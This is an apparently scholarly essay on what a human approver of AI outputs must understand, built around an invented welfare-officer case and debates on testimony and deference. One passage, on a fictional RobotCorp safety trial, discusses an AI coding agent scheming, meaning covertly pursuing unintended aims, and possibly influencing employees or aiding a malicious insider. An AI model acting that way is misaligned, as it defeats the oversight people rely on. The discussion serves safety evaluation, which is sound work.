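# Human approval of AI outputs: testimony, understanding and legitimate endorsement

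## What approval is for, and the terms needed to discuss it

In human approval of AI outputs, an AI system produces something, such as a recommendation, report, proof or proposed action, and a person with the authority to do so decides whether it takes effect. Judges work this way with risk scores, welfare staff with eligibility assessments, and programmers with commands proposed by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Many governments require something similar. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend a human role in public-sector algorithms. Canada, for instance, reserves the final decision for a human when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and the European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".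 Some designers adopt a similar rule themselves. The system in *AllotNet* (2026), which ranks requests for humanitarian aid, can place a person in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

The person approving an output often cannot follow its grounds, meaning the reasons and evidence that make it correct or justified. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy a rule that only requires them to approve or reject it. He also grants that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, when the approver has read a record of the reasoning. An uninformed approval and a deliberated one may look identical to an observer, so the dispute is over what else has to be true for an approval to mean anything.

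### The benefits officer

In an invented case, an officer at a city welfare agency opens the next file in her queue. A family of four receives monthly income support, and an AI system that has compared their file with payroll and address records recommends stopping the payments. Her screen shows a confidence score of 94% and a paragraph of reasons: payroll data have listed a second wage earner at the family's address since March, the two incomes together exceed the limit for a household of that size, and the family did not report the change. Below these are two buttons, approve and reject. The agency's rules give her, not the software, the power to stop the payments, which continue unless she presses approve. She has about forty more files to get through that day.

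Suppose that the wages belong to the mother's brother, who had his post sent to the address for a few weeks and never lived there. The family is still eligible. A lease in his name, for a flat across town, would show this, but it is not on her screen. (For some purposes it helps to suppose instead that the brother did move in and the recommendation is right, since a correct recommendation can still get a bad approval.)

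### Three jobs

Her approval might serve to catch errors, to authorise the decision, or to make someone answerable for it.

People usually think of approval as a way to catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of people inside automated decision systems, distinguishes several kinds of correction. The simplest is correcting a wrong fact, such as the misplaced wage record. An officer might also find that the facts are right but the general rule gives the wrong result in this family's circumstances, or that the recommendations fit the data well and reproduce a social bias in it. The paper's cautionary example is MIDAS, a fraud-detection system run by Michigan's unemployment agency, which accused people and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those findings were wrong, compared with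 44% where a human reviewer took part. An error rate of 44% is still dreadful, and the gap between the two rates is not a clean measure of what the reviewers contributed, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

Approval also has the separate function of authorising. By pressing the button, the officer turns a recommendation into a decision of the agency. Even a correct recommendation remains only a recommendation until someone with the power to stop the payments adopts it. An old version of this idea appears in the American administrative law case *Morgan v. United States*, which a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, summarises as the principle that the one who hears must be the one who decides.

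Approval is also meant to make someone answerable for the decision. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes the human in an automated process partly as someone who can spot misbehaviour and partly as someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. But a person can bear the consequences of a decision without being able to explain it. The agency can discipline the officer for a wrong decision whether or not she could have known better, and Green argues that oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto front-line staff in this way. To be answerable in the fuller sense, she must be able to tell the family why their payments stopped.

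A single approval can do one of these jobs and fail at the others:

- The officer presses approve after four seconds, having read nothing. The agency's rules ask only for her decision, so she has authorised the stop. She has caught no error, and if the family complains she can only read the paragraph back to them.
- A trainee whose delegated powers lapsed last month checks the payroll record against the lease, finds that the brother really did move in, and approves. As a check on errors this is excellent work. As an authorisation it is void.
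- A manager signs three hundred stops in bulk on Friday afternoon and announces that he will take full responsibility for all of them. The public has someone to blame, but no person has looked at the family's file.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list further roles for a human, including giving reasons to the people affected and treating them with dignity. Both roles bear on whether a decision is legitimate, so they matter more for authorising it than for lowering the error rate.

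### Approvers and overseers

An approver is the person whose approval an output needs before it takes effect. An overseer is a person who monitors a system and can intervene, whether or not each output needs their approval. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw a closely related distinction based on what would happen if the human did nothing. Under a mandatory sign-off, the output would not take effect, whereas under a veto it would. If the welfare agency changed its software so that payments stopped automatically after 48 hours unless the officer objected, she would no longer be an approver, though she might still be an overseer.

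The two roles often fall to the same person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that the makers of chatbots and agents tell users to check the results and ask them to approve actions along the way, which blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it. Baum and Laux hold that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without real judgement, has not become an overseer. By their definition, an overseer needs systematic preparation and a position from which to intervene (the EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to the role). Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that effective oversight depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person overseeing can identify them, and whether the available intervention works. The officer can intervene with the reject button, but she does not have the lease in front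 of her.

### Four things an approver might understand

People often say that an approver should "understand" the output. In the officer's case this could mean at least four things:

1. What she is approving and what follows from it. Is this a suspension or a permanent stop? Does it also start recovery of the money the family has received since March?
2. The reasons for it. Does the household's income exceed the limit, and why does that mean, under the rules, that payments should end?
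3. How the system reached it. Which records did it match, and how did they produce this recommendation?
4. How reliable the system is in cases of this kind.

It is often hard to tell what she is approving. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a person shown a prompt like "allow this action?" cannot see what authority they are lending. The timing of the approval also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later step, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

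Reasons and process are easy to confuse because the paragraph on the screen seems to supply both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes the vehicle for understanding something from the thing understood. A driver uses a fuel gauge to form a belief, but the belief is about the fuel. Similarly, the paragraph may help a reader understand the family's situation. It may also describe the computation that produced the recommendation, but it could do either without the other.

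The 94% does not obviously show that the software is reliable, because it is the software's own figure for this file. The officer would want to know something like how many of last year's recommendations to stop payments over an unreported earner proved correct when carefully checked. A system could be accurate overall but often wrong about addresses where relatives collect their post.

Having one of the four does not guarantee having the others. A colleague who telephones the landlord can discover that the reasons are bad without knowing how the software works. An engineer might trace the whole computation and still not know the income rules. An auditor who has checked a thousand files could state the error rate to within a percentage point and have no opinion about this family.

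Much of the dispute about approval depends on which of these four things people have in mind. If a critic complains that the officer doesn't understand what she is signing, and the agency replies that she has studied the system's accuracy figures, they have not yet disagreed, because the critic means the reasons and the agency means the reliability. Philosophers have a related problem. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, finds that those who write about moral understanding do not explicitly ask what its object is, and mostly assume that moral understanding is understanding why something is the case.

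### Terms

On the usual account, knowledge is true belief that a person holds on a good basis and not by luck. The officer knows that the family has two children if this is true and she has seen the birth certificates.

Testimony means telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word, as when the landlord tells her that the brother rents a flat from him. According to *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, one influential definition also requires the speaker to have the relevant competence, authority or credentials, while others do not. The choice of definition affects whether a machine could testify.

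Deference is accepting a claim because a source says so, without weighing the reasons for it oneself. The officer defers to the software if she approves because it recommended approval. A person can also hear testimony without deferring. The landlord, for example, might take the officer through the lease until she can see for herself what it shows. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* draws a similar distinction between deferential and cooperative testimony, and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding.

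Understanding why a claim is true means grasping the reasons for it well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. The officer understands why the payments should continue if she can explain that a non-resident's wages do not count and can tell what would change if the brother moved in.

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps from input to output. The software is opaque to the officer if she cannot trace how a payroll entry led to a recommendation to stop payments. Crootof, Kaminski and Price note that some deep-learning models are opaque even to the people who design them.

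A person endorses an output when they approve it, adopt it as their own judgement and answer for it. The officer endorses the recommendation if she is prepared to tell the family "I decided this, and here is why". If she could honestly say only that the system flagged them, she has approved the recommendation without endorsing it.

A decision is legitimate if the right people made it in the right way, whether or not it is correct. The trainee's decision was not legitimate, even though the brother really had moved in. Being legitimate also differs from looking legitimate. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite an experiment in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. They infer that adding a human could make a decision look more legitimate, whatever the quality of the human's reasons.

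### Knowing that something is so without understanding why

Many people who see an eclipse know that it is happening but could not say why. Grimm gives this example in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. On a view he traces back to Aristotle, these people lack knowledge of the cause.

Some philosophers think that knowing the cause is still not enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but she would naturally keep asking until she saw how the moon's pull and the movement of the water are related. Alison Hills makes a parallel point about morality. A person can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first.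 Hills thinks this person lacks the ability to work with the connection, for example by drawing further inferences from it.

Now suppose that the recommendation is right and the officer knows the software has an excellent record. Many philosophers would say that she can then know that the payments should stop, and even that the reason is a second earner. She may still be unable to say whether wages earned by a lodger or a student son would count.

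Philosophers disagree about how wide the gap is. When someone late for a meeting says only "traffic", the listener seems to understand at once. Grimm takes this as a sign that testimony can pass on understanding when the hearer already has the right concepts. An officer with twenty years' experience might get everything she needs from "second earner since March", while a new recruit would not. Kareem Khalifa goes further and denies that the abilities involved in understanding are anything special. Linda Zagzebski, by contrast, holds that each person has to do the grasping first hand.

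Philosophers also disagree about the reverse case, understanding without knowledge. Suppose the software had made up its paragraph, which happened to be true. Jonathan Kvanvig's view seems to allow that the officer could understand the family's situation from it, provided she fitted the pieces together properly on the evidence she had. Pritchard would say that this kind of luck rules out understanding. Both would agree that feeling as though one understands proves little. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly mistaken.

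### Four views, and where they divide

There are four main views about what the officer's approval needs:

- She must grasp the reasons for stopping the payments herself, and knowing that the software is usually right does not replace this.
- Well-founded reliance is enough: if she has good grounds for trusting the source in cases like this one, she may approve without grasping the reasons, much as people rely on doctors and engineers.
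- A machine cannot vouch for what it says, because it cannot give its word or answer for it, so relying on it differs from taking a colleague's word and someone else has to do the vouching.
- What makes the decision legitimate is that the agency gives reasons in public and the family has real power to contest them, and no state of the officer's mind can substitute for that.

A person could hold more than one of these views. Someone who thinks machines cannot vouch for their outputs might conclude that the officer must understand the reasons, or might rely on the appeals process instead.

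People disagree about whether the approver must know the reasons herself or whether it is enough that an auditor knows them or a public record contains them, whether an AI output is a kind of testimony or more like a gauge reading, and whether a good approval depends mainly on the person or on the procedure around her. Some of the disagreement is factual: whether machine-generated explanations give an officer the real grounds, whether people in her position catch errors, and whether anyone can check an output they do not understand. How much the facts can settle depends on what the approval is for. If it is meant to catch errors, the facts may be nearly decisive. But someone who cares about authorisation could think that the agency wrongs the family even if its officers never miss a mistake.

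## The view that an approver must grasp the reasons

The philosopher Alison Hills made the best-known case for this view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, a woman called Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend whom she knows to be usually trustworthy and reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills thinks that Eleanor has gone wrong. She argues that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so, and not to take someone else's word.

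Hills's objection to Eleanor relying on her friend applies even if the friend is right. In *Moral Testimony*, a later survey of the debate, Hills (2013) rejects several arguments that nobody can get moral knowledge from testimony. One is that there may be no accredited moral experts, but Eleanor only needs someone who is right about this one question. Another is that moral disagreement gives Eleanor reason to doubt her friend, but it gives her just as much reason to doubt herself. Even if Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, she still doesn't understand why, and Hills thinks she should have been aiming for that understanding. Making an AI system more accurate would therefore not answer the objection.

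### What the officer would have to be able to do

Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. A person who understands why a claim is true accepts the claim, is right about what makes it true, and can do six further things. Suppose for the moment that the brother did move in, so that the recommendation to stop the family's payments is correct. The benefits officer understands why the payments should stop if she can do the following:

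1. Follow someone else's explanation. A colleague tells her that the brother's wages count because he lives in the household, and she sees how the conclusion follows.
2. Explain it in her own words. She can tell the mother on the telephone why the payments are stopping, without reading out the paragraph on her screen.
3. Get from the reason to the conclusion. With the recommendation hidden, and only the household's members and incomes in front of her, she would conclude that the payments should stop.
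4. Get from a similar reason to the right conclusion. If the brother's hours fell and the joint income dropped just below the limit, she would conclude that the payments should continue.
5. Get from the conclusion to the reason. Knowing only that the payments should stop, she could go through the file and pick out the brother's wages, and not, say, the family's late reply to a letter.
6. Get from a similar conclusion to its reason. If another family lost its support after a grandmother moved in, she could work out that the grandmother's pension had taken them over the limit.

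An officer who has only read the paragraph can probably follow an explanation and perhaps repeat one. She is more likely to struggle with the reduced hours and the grandmother's pension, because the paragraph doesn't mention them.

In the original version of the case, where the brother never lived at the address, the six abilities would not by themselves reveal the mistake. On Hills's account, people can understand why something is so only if it is so. The officer therefore can't understand why the payments should stop, because they shouldn't, and she might not notice that she lacks this understanding, however well she explains the rule. The abilities do give her a better idea of which fact to check. If she sees that the decision depends on the brother living there, she has a reason to ask for proof of it, which she would not have if she thought of "second earner" as a sort of offence.

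Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's list is too narrow because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. An officer who once lived on income support might know what suddenly losing it does to a family, and it's hard to see which of the six abilities would capture this.

### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Hills says understanding is useful because it helps people judge other cases correctly. She also thinks acting well depends on it. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the dutiful one does something morally worthy. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right, so in her view it is right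 without being morally worthy. An officer who stops the payments because the software recommended it is in much the same position.

How much the moral worth of the officer's action matters depends on what her approval is for. It does not change how much money the family loses or help catch errors. But it is close to what she needs to endorse the decision, because the reasons she gives the family have to be the ones she acted on.

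Eleanor's case is also hard to extend to a welfare agency. Hills has no objection to Eleanor taking her friend's word on whether animals can suffer, since that isn't a moral question. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, calls deference "impure" when one person relies on another only because the other has much more non-moral information. Most of what the officer takes from the software is non-moral: payroll entries, addresses, sums. On Hills's argument, the officer may rely on the software for all of these. The argument applies only to the step from the facts to the claim that the family should lose its income, and where the rules are precise, that step may not contain much moral judgement.

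One of Fileva's examples, about peer review, may support the view better than the case of Eleanor does. Suppose an editor asks someone to review a manuscript, and a second reviewer is better placed to judge it. The first reviewer shouldn't simply copy the second's verdict, even though it is more likely to be right. Fileva calls copying it a practical fault, not a fault in the reviewer's evidence. A natural explanation is that the editor wanted two judgements and would get only one. Similarly, if the agency employs the officer to supply a second judgement, she lets it down by copying the software's, whether or not the question is a moral one.

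### The comparison with informed consent

Medical ethics offers another argument for requiring understanding. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, consent satisfies an institution's rules, for example through a signature on the right form. In the second, which they call autonomous authorisation, a patient intentionally authorises a treatment with substantial understanding and without others controlling the choice. A patient can sign a valid form without autonomously authorising the treatment. Similarly, an officer who presses approve after four seconds has authorised the stop under the agency's rules, but she hardly knows what she is authorising, so she has not met Faden and Beauchamp's second standard.

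Patients need only a fairly modest understanding of a treatment to consent to it. Someone who agrees to take a blood thinner should know what it is for, that it makes bleeding more likely, what might happen without it and what else she could try, but she doesn't need to know any pharmacology. The comparison therefore mainly supports requiring an approver to know what she is approving and what follows from it. It gives some support to requiring her to know how reliable the system is, because a patient would want to know how often a treatment fails. But it doesn't support requiring the abilities Hills describes. A patient who takes the drug because her doctor recommends it, and who knows the risks, has consented even if she couldn't say what the doctor should prescribe to a patient with slightly different symptoms. The comparison also gives no support to requiring an approver to be able to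 trace the system's steps.

The officer needs to understand more than the patient does, however, because she is deciding about another family's rent and food. A patient is free to risk her own health for poor reasons, but the officer's being satisfied with a poor reason does not help the family. So consent seems to set a minimum for authorising a decision and to leave open how much more an approver owes to the people the decision affects.

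### Whether testimony can pass on understanding

Requiring the officer to understand the reasons would add very little to her work if she could gain that understanding from the software's paragraph. Hills thinks testimony usually can't provide it. She compares understanding with know-how: people don't easily learn to swim by listening to instructions, and they don't learn to judge new cases without practising on some.

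Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, finds this puzzling. If a woman tells her friend that what he is about to do is wrong because it's cruel, he can apparently learn both that it is wrong and why. Fileva replies that a belief held on testimony lacks sufficient understanding more or less by definition. Once the friend sees the cruelty for himself, his belief that the act is wrong no longer rests on her word, so he wouldn't need to give it up if she changed her mind.

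Much of this looks like a disagreement about what to count as testimony. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission, which gives the hearer second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. The landlord who takes the officer through the lease is propagating what he knows, and the cooperative testimony Kenneth Boyd describes in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* also seems closer to propagation. None of these writers denies that another person's words can help a hearer understand.

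Propagation has an advantage when the source is a machine. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that people can learn from a language model's output whether or not the model believes it. In their example, a biologist, Sonja, and her colleague Rahij have a running joke in which each accuses the other of having messed up the statistics in their latest paper. When Rahij makes the joke, Sonja thinks back over her draft and realises that there is indeed a mistake. She learns this from Rahij's remark, although Rahij didn't mean it and knew nothing about the mistake. Federica Malfatti has similarly argued that a speaker can sometimes give a hearer understanding that the speaker lacks, for instance by passing on a theory she hasn't grasped.

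So the officer could get understanding from the paragraph, but only if she used it to work out how the income rule applied to this household. One way to tell whether she had would be to imagine that the software withdrew its recommendation an hour later with every record unchanged. If she had worked through the rule, she would still think that the payments should stop and would want to know what was supposed to be wrong with her reasoning, whereas if she had simply deferred, she would have no reason left to stop them.

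### When deferring is the responsible choice

Sliwa mainly argues against the principle that a mature adult does wrong by relying on testimony for moral beliefs, even from a source she knows to be reliable. In one of her counterexamples, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in class and insist that they are only teasing. Susan isn't sure, and suspects that she is making excuses for them, so she asks somebody else whether the pranks are bullying. This seems like the right thing to do. More thinking might not help, because the loyalty that biased her thinking so far could bias further thinking too, and she might talk herself out of the right answer.

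People also differ in skill. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness with learning to read X-rays, which requires seeing a great many before one can tell a sign of disease from a meaningless blotch. A beginner does well to ask for help, and may become more skilled by doing so.

Sliwa therefore thinks something else must be wrong with Eleanor. Intelligent, thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so another equally trustworthy friend could easily have told Eleanor the opposite. Alternatively, she might not be asking for moral advice at all. Sliwa describes a woman who always consults her mother about hard moral decisions and then blames her when they turn out badly. An officer who approves everything so that she can blame the software would be doing the same thing, and Sliwa's defence of testimony would not excuse her.

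David Enoch (2014) goes further, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose, for illustration, that the officer would wrongly stop the payments of ten families in every hundred if she relied on her own judgement, and four if she followed the software. If she insisted on judging for herself, six more families in every hundred would lose money they were entitled to, and her understanding of her reasons would seem a poor justification for their loss.

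In practice the officer rarely has such figures, and she would need them for cases like the one in front of her. The example also assumes that she must choose between the two judgements, although the agency presumably hopes she will catch some errors that the software misses. But if she did have the figures and had to choose, it is hard to see what Hills could say to the six families.

Hills accepts that some people have good reason to rely on others' moral judgement. Her example, taken from the philosopher Karen Jones, is Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and so has good reason to accept what the women he knows tell him. Hills compares such people with drinkers who shouldn't imitate a temperate person by having one glass of wine, because they can't stop there. She and Sliwa disagree less about what Peter should do than about whether something is missing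 when he does it, and Sliwa would attribute anything missing to Peter's ignorance rather than to his asking others.

Enoch accepts that something is fishy about moral deference even when it is justified. He suggests people want moral judgements to come with the right emotions, directed at whatever makes the act good or bad. He also thinks the unease extends to opaque evidence about morality, whether or not it comes from a person. A bare confidence score of 94% would be a fairly pure example of such evidence.

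### A method for making understanding testable

An agency that wanted its approvers to understand the reasons would need a way to check whether they did. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose such a method for people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI. These people often rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that it no longer does, because developers are in a hurry and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anybody understanding them.

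They start from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding, in which someone who understands a topic is committed to a connected body of information about it. The information is based on fact and responds to reasons and evidence, and the person can use it to draw inferences, to argue and perhaps to act. Elgin's account covers a whole topic, whereas Hills's concerns the reasons for a single claim. Elgin's also allows "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that aren't literally true but are true enough to bring out something important. The welfare software uses a simplification when it treats the address where people get their post as their home. This is harmless for most families, but not for one whose relative only collects his letters there. The method requires somebody to find the simplifications in an argument and ask whether each is true enough for the decision.

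The results of such work go into a document called the Understanding Basis. It records whether the argument holds together, how it connects to evidence, which simplifications it uses and whether it fits with what outside sources say. The decision maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, whose main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". To support this claim, she has to show that she grasps four objects:

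- The safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy.
- The system in its context, including the environment in which it will operate.
- The decision itself: what it is for, and what happens if it is wrong.
- The choice of this decision over the alternatives, which the paper calls frame selection.

A decision maker who grasped everything else could still fail on frame selection by answering the wrong question. The benefits officer, for example, could think clearly about whether to stop the payments today but never consider writing to the family first.

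For each object the decision maker has to demonstrate five capabilities. The table describes them, with an invented equivalent for the officer.

| Capability | What the decision maker can do | What the officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Get from the wage record and the income rules to a stop |
| Explain | Give an account in her own words to someone who challenges it | Tell the mother why, without the screen |
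| Predict | Say what would change if the evidence or the conditions changed | Say what follows if the brother lives elsewhere |
| Challenge | Think of plausible ways in which the argument could fail | Ask whether post at an address proves residence |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible | Name a document that would settle where he lives, and say whether she can get it |

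Reasoning, explaining and predicting overlap with the abilities Hills lists. Challenging isn't clearly on her list, and it would have helped the family most. The proposed tests include defending the safety case without automated help and responding to a plausible but logically flawed argument generated by AI.

The method lets the decision maker rely on other people for parts of the case. She states which parts those are and which she can reconstruct and defend herself. Barrett and colleagues call her reliance on others for a part "warranted deference" if she knows what role that part plays and has defensible grounds for trusting the people who produced it. She also keeps a register of what she doesn't fully grasp, recording how far she grasps each item and whether her decision depends on grasping it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, she can record the gap and move on. Otherwise she must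 fill the gap, justify deferring to someone who can, or decline to decide. The officer could safely be ignorant of how the software converts weekly wages into monthly ones, provided the totals are right, but not of how it determines who lives at an address.

Fileva argues against Hills that a lack of understanding can't be what makes deference suspect, because people constantly rely on moral intuitions they can't explain, and few philosophers think this improper. An experienced officer may well sense that something is wrong with a file before she can say why. Under the method, a decision maker records any such unease and treats it as a reason to look for an awkward fact that the argument obscures. If the unease remains after the search, it counts as a possible flaw in the case.

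### What the two trials showed

For the main trial, a team of four spent twelve weeks playing experts and decision makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write some of the robots' software. The team focused on mistakes and scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case about scheming, and the team tried to use it as part of RobotCorp's own safety case.

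DeepMind's case didn't fit the decision because its claim was about deployment inside Google, where DeepMind could assume certain kinds of oversight. The case also concerned severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The team restricted the agent to product development, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. A comparison with guidance on human insiders also showed that the case didn't cover the possibility that the AI might influence employees or help a malicious one.

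The other trial applied the method on paper to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. The team could sketch an Understanding Basis for the argument and identify some less well-supported steps. But the sketch had to cover a general category of system instead of a particular one, and it relied more on theory and indirect evidence.

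Barrett and colleagues conclude that people can apply the method and that it improves the engineering. The RobotCorp trial gives this some support, because the analysis changed what the company was deciding. But the company was imaginary, the method's inventor supported the team that tried it, and no other team attempted the same task without the method. There was also too little evidence about the new controls to fully check how well the argument connected to the facts.

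The trials provide even less evidence about whether decision makers would understand more. The team devised tests for all four objects and all five capabilities, but nobody took them. The closest thing to a result is that team members who prepared the personal statements found gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the case. That is plausible and rather encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tests can distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has learned to talk about it.

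The method's use is also limited by the effort it takes. The officer can't write a Personal Understanding Statement for each of forty files a day. The manager who decides whether the agency should use the software might reasonably write one. The officer could still use the register's question about which gaps her decision depends on.

### Decisions that depend on experts

A strict requirement to grasp the reasons would rule out most decisions people make with expert help. A health minister who approves a vaccine usually can't reconstruct the trial statistics, and few judges could explain the chemistry behind a DNA match. The same problem arises in Barrett and colleagues' own method, where a chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues don't settle how the chief executive could show that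 the whole chain deserves her trust. If approval can't rest on such deference, large organisations could hardly approve anything complicated, with or without AI.

One reply is that understanding is an ideal but not a requirement for permissible approval. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell allows that deferring might almost always be the right choice, even if it could have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that people would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. This reply saves the view from absurdity, but leaves it offering little guidance to an agency that wants to know when its officer may approve an output.

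A better reply is that the approver must grasp only the reasons that her decision depends on and that her institution relies on her to judge. She may defer on the rest if she knows she is deferring and can say why the source deserves deference. The minister would have to understand why the vaccine's benefits justify a certain rate of side effects, but not how the statisticians estimated the rate. The officer would have to see that the brother's wages count only if he lives with the family, but could take the payroll totals on trust. This is demanding for someone with forty files to review, but it isn't absurd. Most approvals would still rest partly on trust, however, and Hills's abilities provide no test of when trust in a source is well founded.

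## The view that well-founded reliance on a source is enough

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He can imagine looking into any one of them, but not all, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes years of training to follow. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If he is right, an approver who relies on a well-chosen source is forming a belief the way nearly everyone forms nearly all of theirs.

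### When refusing to defer is less rational

Suppose an analyst at the welfare agency has investigated the family's income, and the benefits officer has good reason to think that he did it properly. Hardwig thinks this gives her good reason to believe what the analyst tells her, even if she could not have done the investigation and could not assess or understand his evidence. If it didn't, Hardwig points out, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. But he doesn't count her reasons, which are about the analyst, as evidence about the income, since hearing of the analyst's work doesn't strengthen the case for stopping the payments.

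Hardwig also argues that refusing to defer can be irrational. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who asked the experts. A layperson can raise objections, but only the experts can judge them, so she may have to accept that her objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. Hardwig accepts that she can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree, she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on a non-rational basis.

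Laypeople sometimes do better than this suggests. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), a philosophy blog post, gives the example of ACT-UP, an AIDS activist group that successfully challenged credentialed experts on highly technical questions. The post adds that this probably takes a lot of organisation and works only on narrow topics. But the mother's case concerns a very narrow topic, where her brother lives, and she knows more about it than the agency does.

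Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then analysed the data to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig leaves his readers to conclude either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it or that only the group knows it. If only the group knows it, the agency might know that the payments should stop even though no officer does.

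In the physics case, somebody worked out each number. Hardwig thinks this is essential because a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. It is less clear where the chain ends when the officer relies on software. The engineers know how they built it and an auditor may know its error rate, but perhaps nobody has looked into this family's income. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Ted Mark proposed treating a language model as a reporter of what some expert would say. A user may then believe the output if the expert is an authority on the subject and does assert the claim, the model reports experts reliably, and the user has good grounds for thinking so. The chain then ends with a person again, but only for questions an expert has answered, and no expert has said anything about the brother's address. A defender of relying on the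 welfare software therefore has to argue that a good enough record can justify deference by itself.

### Whether trust has to be earned

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs evidence that a source is reliable before believing it. David Hume thought people are entitled to believe testimony because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker, a modern philosopher with a related view, thinks hearers must watch for signs that a particular speaker is insincere or incompetent. Thomas Reid thought instead that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them and are right to do so. C. A. J. Coady defends a similar view, partly because nobody has enough first-hand experience to check whether testimony in general is reliable.

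Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is not sure the evidence is so hard to get. A small child who hears adults talk about the cat can usually see that they are looking at the cat, and might conclude that people tend to talk about things they are in a position to know about.

If Hume's side is right, the officer needs positive evidence that the software is reliable with files like this one before she relies on it. If Reid's side is right, she could rely on it until she had a reason for doubt, provided that trust by default extends to machines at all (which depends partly on whether a machine's output is testimony). In practice, she may need to do nearly the same thing either way. Goldman imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He is entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.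 Similarly, an officer who knows that the software infers where people live from where they get their post already has a reason for doubt. Whichever side is right, an agency about to use the software on thousands of families can test it first, so it has little excuse for trusting it by default.

### Authority, and whether it replaces one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). One party has authority over another person if she would conform better to the reasons she already has by following its directives than by acting on her own view of those reasons. Raz had governments in mind, but the test is easy to apply to the officer. She already has reasons to pay eligible families and not to pay ineligible ones. If she would do this better by following the software, the software passes the test.

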